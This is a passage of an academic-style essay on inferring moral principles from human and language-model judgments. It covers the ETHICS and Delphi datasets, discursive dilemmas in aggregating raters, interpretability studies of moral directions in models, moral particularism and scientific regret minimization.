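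The theory behind each part determined what workers were asked. For justice, workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating someone differently. For virtue ethics, they described people who showed particular character traits. One deontology task was about excuses. If someone asks a friend to walk the dog, "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" might be a good excuse, but "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not. This format assumes that duties can give way to other considerations, as Ross believed, so no answer could show that a duty is absolute.

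For utilitarianism, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, as a typical American would see it. None of these rankings was a judgment about right and wrong, but Hendrycks and colleagues applied a model trained on them to a trolley problem with three people on one track and one on the other. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and not pulling it at −7.9, which they describe as "in keeping with utilitarianism". The assumption that a more pleasant outcome is preferable, even if someone has to die for it, comes from utilitarianism itself and not from the workers' rankings. The model was also unreliable about pleasantness, since it scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

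*JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese dataset with the same five categories. Its raters can differ from the English-speaking raters about which excuses are reasonable, but the division of morality into these five categories stays fixed.

### Dropping the disputed cases

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For longer stories they used a section of Reddit where people describe something they did and others vote on whether they were in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. Rawls had also wanted competent judges to tend to agree. Selecting for agreement makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge, which is how they present the dataset, but it works less well for finding principles.

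Promises show why. Suppose that people approve of breaking a promise only when the gain outweighs the weight they give the promise, and that these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 50. If the gain is 10, a fifth of people will approve, and if it is 40, four-fifths will. A filter that requires 95 per cent agreement removes every case with a gain between 2.5 and 47.5. A rule with a weight of 5 and a rule with a weight of 45 then fit all the remaining cases perfectly, though they disagree about most of the promises that people find hard. Strict utilitarianism, which gives promises no weight, fails only in those of the remaining cases where the gain is 2.5 or less.

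Held-out cases would not reveal this problem, because they went through the same filter. Hendrycks and colleagues did keep about 1,000 disputed Reddit stories separate, to test whether models could recognise disagreement. The models did poorly, with the best of three scoring 69 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100.

The filter also depends on who the raters are. The workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When Indian raters judged the commonsense test cases, their answers matched the official labels 93.9 per cent of the time. Some mismatches may be mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues take the result as a sign of some cultural disagreement. A case can therefore look clear-cut only because the raters included nobody who would dispute it.

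The instructions given to raters narrow the data further. Annotators in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* had to assume ordinary circumstances and set aside law and etiquette unless directly relevant. When measuring agreement with the majority label, the analysis leaves out items without a usable one, but it keeps the full range of principles that people cited. This is better than discarding disputed items altogether, because a later modeller can still see which considerations people disagreed about.

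### Language models as raters

Some researchers use language models in place of human survey respondents. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with people from three earlier studies of kidney allocation. They presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*, Pennsylvania State University). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

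In one experiment on choosing between transplant patients, when one patient was better in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed and the models chose the same patient. In pairs designed to divide people, most of the models often chose the patient that the majority of people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to time spent waiting. A dataset limited to near-unanimous cases would have made the models look like good substitutes for people.

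In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the 28 pairs of patients from Freedman and colleagues' study. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could still prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other differences. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A modeller who used these models' answers would find a simple principle that does not fit human judgments.

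The models' answers also varied much less. In a set of 14 pairs with different ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents, 17.31 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice. For the models the figure ranged from 0.24 to 6.19 per cent. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the human answers came from many people and each model's answers came from asking it 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that people who use a deployed system also get repeated answers from a single model. The coin-flip results are stronger evidence of a difference, since a single person can choose to flip a coin. People chose that option across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in Fetzer's article that people may flip a coin because they do not want to accept agency.

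Further training on human choices helped only partly. The researchers trained the models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When flipping a coin was also allowed, the trained models flipped fairly often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some error was unavoidable, because the models received a description of the patients but not of the rater. If two raters would choose differently between the same patients, a single prediction must be wrong about at least one of them.

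### Three consistent judges

Results also depend on which people do the rating. The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want. They found that none of six personal characteristics, including age, gender, income and religion, reversed any preference. Countries differed more in the strength of their preferences. Those in an "Eastern" cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and those in a "Southern" cluster had a stronger preference for sparing women. The countries in this comparison supplied between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so an average over all respondents would mostly reflect the countries with the most respondents.

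Combining judgments can cause problems even if the raters are perfectly representative and make no mistakes. Suppose the man in Sidgwick's example breaks the promise to his aunt and moves her savings out of the failing bank, and three judges consider what he did. They all accept the principle that he acts wrongly if and only if the promise still binds him and the danger is not serious enough to justify breaking a binding promise.

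| | Does the promise still bind him? | Would the danger justify breaking it? | Does he act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts are that the promise binds him, that nothing justifies breaking it, and that he does nothing wrong by breaking it. No consistent set of principles can imply all three verdicts and the principle that every judge accepts. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Adding raters does not solve it, because a thousand judges of each kind would produce the same majorities.

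The modeller can restore consistency either by deriving the verdict from the majority's reasons, which makes the man's act wrong, or by taking the direct vote on the act, which makes it permissible. If the survey asks only the third question, as many datasets do, the conflict never appears and the modeller adopts the direct vote by default.

Rankings can fail in a similar way. One judge might rank three patients *a*, *b*, *c*, another *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three judges then prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*, so no single ranking matches all three majorities. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three patients the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A modeller who saw only the scores would conclude that the judges were indifferent, although each has a definite ranking.

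Recording the share of judges who hold each view, instead of the majority verdict, avoids the contradiction. Two-thirds of the judges think the promise is binding, one-third think the danger would justify breaking it, and one-third think the man acts wrongly. These figures are consistent because they only count judges. But they do not settle whether he acts wrongly, so anyone who needs a verdict still has to choose how to reach one.

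### Averaging raters or modelling them separately

The best argument for averaging is that it cancels out mistakes. If a question has a right answer and each of five raters independently has a 70 per cent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40 per cent, averaging makes the result worse, and the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

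More careful forms of averaging allow for differences in annotators' reliability. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) combines more than 250,000 annotations of the moral values in social media posts, news and forum discussions. Because the annotators disagreed substantially, the method estimates which kinds of error each tends to make and produces a probability for each label. It assumes only that annotators are right more often than wrong. That is reasonable when they are judging whether a post appeals to loyalty or to fairness, but harder to defend when they are judging whether an act is wrong, because the method would then treat an unusual moral view as a tendency to make errors.

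Recent work suggests that much disagreement between raters is not error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, highlighting the words that justified their choice. The words highlighted by two annotators overlapped about as much when they disagreed on the label as when they agreed (an average of 0.586 against 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1, not a significant difference). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Different thresholds explain this better than carelessness, though a careless annotator might also highlight an obvious slur. If the same is true of moral judgments, two raters may weigh features identically but differ in how bad an act must be before they call it wrong, and a majority label would hide the principle they share.

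Researchers can try to recover such patterns by modelling each rater. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds to a language model a component that learns how each annotator tends to label the moral content of texts. This improved predictions of individual annotators' labels, which would not happen if their disagreements were random noise. The method has no strong way of combining these predictions into a collective one, so the problem of the three judges remains unsolved.

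Separate models also need enough data from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that in one large dataset of emotions, annotators labelled between 3 and 4,800 examples each. Three answers are too few to infer a person's moral principles. One compromise is to group raters who tend to agree and model each group. Another, called jury learning, predicts the verdicts of a jury selected from different social groups, but it requires personal details such as race, religion and politics. The modeller has to define the groups in both methods, and in jury learning also has to decide how many seats each group gets.

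Averaging is therefore easiest to justify when data are scarce, or when a hospital needs one policy and can defend its voting rule. To find principles, it is usually better to fit individuals or groups first and then compare the results, because a majority can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent, as with the three judges. Researchers can do this only if the designers publish every rater's answers, including the coin flips and the disputed cases.

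## Models that predict judgments without stating principles

With enough ratings, a modeller can leave out principles and train a program to predict what people would say about a case. The best-known program of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities put online in October 2021. Users typed a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and got a verdict, such as "it's bad". A later version of the Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, reports that the public had sent it over four million queries. Delphi returns only verdicts, so anyone who wants principles has to infer them from its answers or look for them inside the program.

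### Delphi and its data

Delphi's designers combined existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that about 1.5 million of these judgments concern everyday situations, 144,000 come from short stories, 28,000 concern social prejudice and 21,000 come from the ETHICS dataset. Most of the raters were educated white Americans who did small paid tasks online.

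The designers used templates to turn every judgment into a question and answer, then trained a language model on these pairs. The model, which has 11 billion parameters, had already been trained on a large body of text and on questions about how the world works. This earlier training matters because a verdict on telling a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, depends on knowing what would happen to the child.

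According to the later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's verdicts matched the raters' on 92.8 per cent of held-out items, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The 2025 account adds scores of 79.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these figures don't show how well the models of 2026 would do. The comparison also favours Delphi, which had trained on judgments from the same datasets, while GPT-4 was given no examples. When the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8 per cent, higher than GPT-4's. Much of Delphi's lead may therefore come from familiarity with these raters and this answer format.

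Delphi needed surprisingly few ratings to do well. It scored 86.9 per cent when trained on a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgments, and 93.2 per cent on the same measure when trained on the full set. The underlying model had probably already learned a good deal about moral opinion from ordinary text. If so, Delphi's verdicts also depend on the views of the people who wrote that text, who were not chosen as raters.

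Delphi was also good at adjusting to context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In a test with 259 situations, adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases by the same amount.

Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's verdicts reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgement. They accept that some choices remained, and several were substantial. They included judgments about manners as well as about right and wrong, citing work that denies any clear line between moral and conventional norms. They included the data on prejudice specifically to counteract social biases. Some of the training examples in the Norm Bank are general claims close to principles, such as "it is rude to judge people by their appearance",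 so Delphi did not learn only from particular cases.

The designers added more of their own guidance when they tried to reduce prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of these statements. It disagreed with only 0.2 per cent when "have" was replaced with "should have", perhaps because the original wording can also be read as a claim about how the world is. Extra training on questions the designers selected reduced disagreement with the original wording from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The designers also made a separate hybrid version that does contain stated principles, which they supplied by adding ten moral rules from a theory by the philosopher Bernard Gert.

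### Giving Delphi a moral questionnaire

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, reason that if Delphi can judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles. It must at least have learned some regularity, but that regularity may concern words rather than morally relevant features. The verdicts on the bear fit the principle that killing an animal is permissible when a person's life depends on it, but they also fit a tendency to give a better verdict whenever the word "save" appears. A question about killing a child to save a bear would help to distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi made mistakes on questions of this kind that people rarely make, and give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example.

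To find out what Delphi had learned, Fraser and colleagues gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use to study moral outlooks. They had to adapt the questionnaires because people answer on scales of up to seven points, while Delphi could only classify a statement as good, bad or neutral. For one questionnaire, they rewrote each statement in ten ways and counted the answers. In parts of another, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct denial, so they added milder denials, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected those.

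The first questionnaire has 44 items on personal autonomy, community and divinity. Delphi gave most weight to autonomy and least to community. The second is based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. The third measures two parts of utilitarian thinking. Delphi agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight, and with none about harming some people for the greater good.

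This looks like a coherent moral outlook, but it predicted Delphi's verdicts on particular cases only moderately well. Someone who rejects harm for the greater good should refuse to divert the trolley, but Delphi's output was "It's ok". Its verdicts were against pushing the man off the footbridge and against eight other sacrifices of one person for several. Five other stories described disgusting but harmless acts, including a family eating their dog after a car killed it. People who base their morality on autonomy tend not to condemn such acts, but Delphi classified all five as wrong.

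Predictions based on the questionnaires were therefore right for nine of the fifteen cases. A cruder rule, on which anything violent, disgusting or odd is wrong, would have been right for all but the trolley case. It would also fit most of Delphi's verdicts on 16 breaches of convention. Delphi labelled 11 of these wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad, though people rated such acts at only about 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. The cruder rule was devised after the verdicts were known, and it doesn't explain the questionnaire answers. Still, it shows how easily a researcher can describe a program in terms of a moral theory when a simpler description fits its verdicts better.

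Delphi's designers chose to treat manners and morals alike, which may partly explain the verdict on the salad. Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's answers. It scored 3.5 out of 10 for the claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition, but 10 for the claim that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the moral views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of its ratings. Earlier surveys had found, for example, that liberals emphasise care and fairness, and that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to favour giving everyone's welfare equal weight. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody had recorded these raters' political views. The researchers relied instead on general studies of workers on the marketplace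 that many of the raters came from.

Delphi had also changed before Fraser and colleagues tested it. They say the media had reported that an early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but the version they tested responded with "It's acceptable". The original raters were the same, so the change almost certainly came from something the designers did after the launch. Someone who saw only the later version could easily attribute its verdict to the raters.

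### Moral categories inside language models

Researchers can also look for principles inside a model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Texts that share a feature may lie in the same direction from texts without it.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion internal numbers. Their method starts with about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations, and others about breaches of social convention. For the care foundation, let *a* be the average hidden state for scenarios about care and *b* the average for comparison scenarios. The direction for care is

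*v* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|

where dividing by the length |*a* − *b*| makes every direction equally long. A new text with hidden state *h* then gets the score *v* · *h*, which is higher the further the text lies in the care direction.

The researchers tested these scores on Reddit posts that people had already labelled with moral foundations. In each of the seven models without further training as assistants, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts. Some of the separations may have been weak, because the researchers report only that each scored above 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They also added multiples of each direction to the hidden states while the models answered a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily in the way the researchers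 expected.

Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts, rather than being entirely about harm. The evidence for that is limited because they sorted the scenarios into the five foundations before calculating anything, so the method would have produced five directions whatever the model had learned. The Reddit test shows that the models contain information about distinctions people make when labelling posts, but not that the models would divide morality into five without being given the categories. A rival theory has seven moral domains, and the same method might well find seven directions.

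Part of their work came closer to discovering categories. They used programs that break hidden states into recurring components, called features, without using moral labels. In one model, some features close to the care direction responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Moral foundations theory treats these as one concern, so the distinction did not come from the five supplied categories. But the researchers looked only at the features closest to those categories, and a language model wrote the first descriptions of what the features meant.

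Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, also started with supplied categories, adding liberty to the usual five foundations, but asked how the resulting directions were related. The study used 32 moral sentences and matching neutral ones to find a direction for each foundation in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. It compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions, including tense, topic and grammatical correctness. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional charge rather than morality, a possibility the experiment did not test.

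The average cosine for the non-moral examples rose from 0.013 to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson compared them with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of giving each distinction its own set. That is twice the figure for morality, and it comes entirely from the design of the comparison. A researcher who had used the shared set for moral sentences alone could have reported a strong moral unity that was mostly an artefact.

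Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The model's directions did not form these groups. The most frequent pairing was care with sanctity, in 10 of the model's 16 layers. This could have been a discovery, since nobody supplied the pairing, but the test was too weak to tell. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, there would have been a one in ten probability of that happening by chance.

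### One mechanism for morals and manners

A component that affects moral verdicts may not be specifically moral. If a test uses only moral sentences, a component that responds to anything good or bad, or to the word "morally", will look moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities.

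The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, manners, artistic quality or the quality of evidence, and a third group described better and worse things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 with sufficient agreement. They then gave these pairs to 14 open models, with and without the word "morally" at the end.

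The researchers focused on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. They first used a separate set of moral phrases to identify the ten heads in each model that seemed most important for moral verdicts. They then copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

Those heads were just as important for other evaluations as for moral ones. With "morally" in the phrase, their share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, art and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads eliminated 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts in 400 scenarios from ETHICS, while removing ten random heads eliminated only 1 to 3 per cent. Many of the features that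 had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally".

The models could still tell the categories apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' answers matched the annotators' 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of eight models, removing the category information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent, more than it weakened verdicts in the other categories. A model can therefore identify a question as moral and still answer it mostly with the mechanism it uses for manners.

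Liga and colleagues also supplied their categories, but they designed the experiment so that it could show no distinction between morality and other norms, and for the attention heads it largely showed none. They wrote down how they would interpret each possible result before testing the models. Their result is therefore more informative than finding a category that the researchers had built into the method.

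None of this work has found a moral principle. A direction for care indicates that a text is about care, and a general mechanism for evaluation helps turn a description into a verdict. A principle would also specify which features make an act wrong and how they combine. Reblitz-Richardson came closest to studying how they combine, using 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations explained on average about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, against about 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. Most of what distinguished a dilemma was therefore specific to the conflict. However, the method compared dilemmas with neutral sentences and did not measure verdicts, so it cannot show whether moral reasons combine additively.

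### Similar verdicts with different motives

A model can reproduce people's verdicts while relying on different assumptions about why an act is good. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) compared five language models with people from an earlier study. The people and the models judged a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. The two human samples had 125 and 742 people, and each model answered as 200 imaginary people for every version of the story in each sample.

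The table shows how average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
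| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models all rated the doctor more favourably for reporting the fraud, and rated the report as more dutiful. Every model also rated it as showing a greater desire to help others, but people did not. People suspected more hostility towards the colleague, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little and in different directions.

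A modeller could fit two principles to these answers. The people's ratings suggest that reporting shows good character mainly because it is a duty. The models' ratings fit that principle, but also one on which reporting is good because it is meant to help. The two principles would lead to different judgments of a doctor who reports a fraud that has already stopped, when nobody will benefit. Comparing only the character ratings would miss this difference. Wu and Dreher also found that a high correlation can hide a failure in the verdicts themselves. In the smaller sample, Llama's average character ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, although Llama rated silence and going to the press almost identically. That correlation was based on only four averages.

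The motive ratings do not show the reasoning behind the verdicts. The four motives came from the earlier human study, and each respondent rated motives and character together, so neither people nor models necessarily inferred a motive first. Many of the models' ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which makes relationships between them harder to detect. Even so, the increase in the models' ratings of helpful motives is too consistent to dismiss as a difference in how they used the scale.

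### Moral labels without human raters

Delphi learned from human labels, but a recent method dispenses with them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, published in January 2026, used the method on four open language models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. It gives each model a set of claims, such as "it's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the most coherent way to label them true or false. In outline, a set of labels gets the score

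score = Σ log *P*(label of *i* | claim *i* and all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The first part is high if the model could predict each label from the others. The penalty prevents the program from accepting, for instance, both that *a* is better than *b* and that *b* is better than *a*. The search starts with a few random labels and repeatedly changes them, keeping changes that raise the score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck too early.

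The resulting labels agreed with the human ones on at least 81 per cent of 2,024 Norm Bank items for every model. This was better than the assistant versions of the same models, and at least about as good as training on human labels. The figure isn't directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8 per cent, because the items and the answer format were different. But it supports the suspicion that ordinary text already contains much of what Delphi learned from its ratings.

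The method resembles reflective equilibrium in searching for coherence, but it produces no principles and starts from random labels instead of initial moral commitments. In the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues, opposite principles could score equally well once initial commitments had no weight. In this method, the model's predictions take the place of those commitments, and they come from human writing. The labels therefore still depend on human judgments, even though no human raters supplied them. The method hides whose judgments these are, since nobody can list the people who wrote the text or say how much each of them influenced the result. Both datasets had also been public for years, so some of the human answers may have been in that text.

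Researchers still choose which questions the models answer. On the utilitarian part of ETHICS, the labels were much less accurate, and accuracy rose only from 52 to 60 per cent for the smaller Llama model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the human raters for that part had only ranked situations by how pleasant they were for one person. One item compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who giggles throughout in one and gets tired enough for a nap in the other. Because the task requires hardly any utilitarian reasoning, the low score is weak evidence that the models are bad at it.

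The results on prejudice are also difficult to interpret. On the Delphi research's statements about human rights, the method reduced errors from about 12 per cent to 4.1 per cent, but the benchmark counts agreement as correct for every statement. A method that rewards labels for predicting each other can therefore raise its score by labelling similar statements alike. A fairer test would include claims about rights that nobody should have.

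### Particularism

Some philosophers who doubt that morality has rules have been drawn to models that predict judgments without stating any. Moral particularism, whose best-known defender is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is the view that moral competence does not require principles. In *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021) summarises Dancy as denying both that there are general moral principles and that a morally good person is someone who has them. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that, in particular cases, "judgment depends on perception" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

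Suppose someone kills an attacker in self-defence. A defender of principles can say that killing is wrong except in self-defence, and that this rule makes the act permissible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists can reach the same verdict but explain it by the features of this case, such as the attack and the life saved. They can still accept some universal statements. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, everybody can agree that murder is always wrong, because the statement is trivial.

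Dancy's main argument for particularism is holism, the view that the force of a reason depends on the case. Cecchini, in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, finds this argument unconvincing. A short principle can describe reasons of this kind, as the conditional rule for the trolley ratings did. Particularists therefore need the stronger claim that the effects of features vary in ways no reasonably short set of principles can describe.

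Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people can classify situations without principles. A network stores what it has learned as many numerical connections, none of which looks like a rule. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion with small networks that classified moral cases, and in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he uses them to question whether such networks support it.

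Guarini's argument relies on surveyable standards, which are short and simple enough for a person to grasp. Such a standard can be contributory, like Ross's duties, meaning that it counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. When people argue by analogy, they compare cases in several respects and to different degrees. For example, breaking a promise to visit a friend is more like breaking a promise to repay a loan than like forgetting a birthday, because the first two acts both break a promise. Guarini sees contributory standards as attempts to put into words the respects in which cases are similar. A standard about promises may therefore describe how a network that treats the two broken promises as similar is organised, even though the network doesn't store the standard as a sentence.

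This is a good answer to the argument that a system without written rules has no principles, but it doesn't show that standards can describe everything a network does. Small networks trained on few cases are also easier to describe than a model with 11 billion parameters.

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) gives a broader account of how moral competence could develop without explicit rules. Children become fluent in a language before anyone teaches them much grammar, mainly by forming expectations about what they hear and correcting those expectations. Railton thinks they learn to recognise morally relevant features in a similar way. By the end of their first year, they begin to distinguish intended from unintended actions. At three or four, they sometimes refuse to follow an adult's rule because they think it is harmful or unfair, which is hard to explain if they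 learn morality only by absorbing adults' rules.

On this account, moral judgment depends on general abilities, such as imagining outcomes and understanding other minds. Railton cites brain imaging evidence that moral judgment relies heavily on a network of regions that people also use for memory and imagination. The language models that Liga and colleagues studied likewise use one mechanism for moral and other evaluations. This resemblance is only suggestive, because a model could share a mechanism between tasks for quite different reasons than a brain does.

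Railton's comparison with language gives particularism less support than it might seem to. Fluent speakers rarely consult grammatical rules, but linguists can still write grammars that describe much of how they speak. The same could be true of morality. About 80 per cent of Railton's students would divert the trolley, and about 75 per cent would not push the man off the footbridge. People can find such verdicts compelling without being able to state a principle that justifies them, but a principle may still describe their judgments.

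Delphi is an imperfect test of Railton's account because it learned from short descriptions with labels attached, whereas the children in Railton's examples act, see how others respond, share things and help strangers. Delphi's mistake about the salad therefore doesn't refute the claim that moral competence can come from experience, and its high accuracy offers little support for that claim.

A predictor can still provide some evidence about particularism. If it succeeds on held-out cases, the judgments must contain some pattern, because nobody could extend a list of unrelated verdicts to new cases. Particularists can accept this and reply that the pattern is too complicated to state. That reply would look weak if ten short principles reproduced nearly all of an accurate predictor's verdicts on new cases, and much stronger if accuracy kept rising as researchers added hundreds of exceptions.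 This test is only partial, because the result would depend on the vocabulary used to state the principles, and failing to find a short list would not prove that none exists. Delphi also missed about 7 per cent of its held-out items, and the unusual exceptions that interest particularists could easily be among them.

A model that predicts moral judgments cannot settle the dispute between particularists and defenders of principles about what makes an act right. Both sides agree that the killing in the self-defence case is permissible, and they could agree about every other case. A model that predicted all these verdicts perfectly would fit both views equally well.

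## Using a neural network to correct a theory of moral judgment

A model that predicts judgments without stating principles can still help someone looking for principles. If it keeps predicting a certain kind of verdict correctly and a stated theory keeps getting it wrong, the theory has probably left something out. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) built a procedure on this idea in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. The modeller fits two models to the same choices: a flexible neural network and a simple theory whose weights all have readable names. The modeller then finds the cases where the two predictions differ most, adds a principle that would close the gap, and fits the theory again. The modeller repeats this until the theory predicts about as well as the network.

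In machine learning, regret is the loss that a better choice would have avoided. A theory can't be expected to predict noise, so the procedure counts only the theory's errors on judgments that the network can predict. The study, published in final form in April 2020, used 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. In all the dilemmas it used, an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

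### Why the largest errors mislead

Statisticians often improve a model by looking at where it disagrees most with the data. Let *f* be the true share of people who would save the left-hand group in some dilemma, *y* the share in the records, and *g* the theory's prediction. The records contain random noise with variance σ², so *y* differs a little from *f*. If E stands for the average over all dilemmas, the average squared residual is

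E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the theory's real error, which the modeller wants to find. The second is noise, which no theory could predict. Agrawal and colleagues call *y* − *g* the raw residual.

Noise is most misleading when the modeller looks only at the dilemmas with the largest raw residuals. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest shift it causes will average about 19 points among 10 dilemmas, but about 40 points among 10,000. In a large dataset, noise may therefore account for most of the largest raw residuals.

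The alternative is to compare the theory with the network's prediction, written *f̂*. The difference *f̂* − *g* is the smoothed residual, and its average square is

E[(*f̂* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)² + 2(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*) + (*f̂* − *f*)²]

The noise term has gone, but the network's own errors have replaced it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the smoothed residuals are the better guide when

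E[2(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*) + (*f̂* − *f*)²] < σ²

If the network is typically wrong by 4 points, and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, the middle term averages out to zero and the left side is 4² = 16. With noise of 10 points, the right side is 100, so the modeller should use the network. A network trained on too little data might be wrong by 12 points, which makes the left side 144, and the modeller should then use the raw data. Training on more data reduces the network's errors, so with enough data the network should be more accurate than the raw data. The researchers confirmed this on artificial data from a known curve, where the smoothed residuals tracked the theory's real errors more closely than the raw ones did once the network's error was smaller than the noise.

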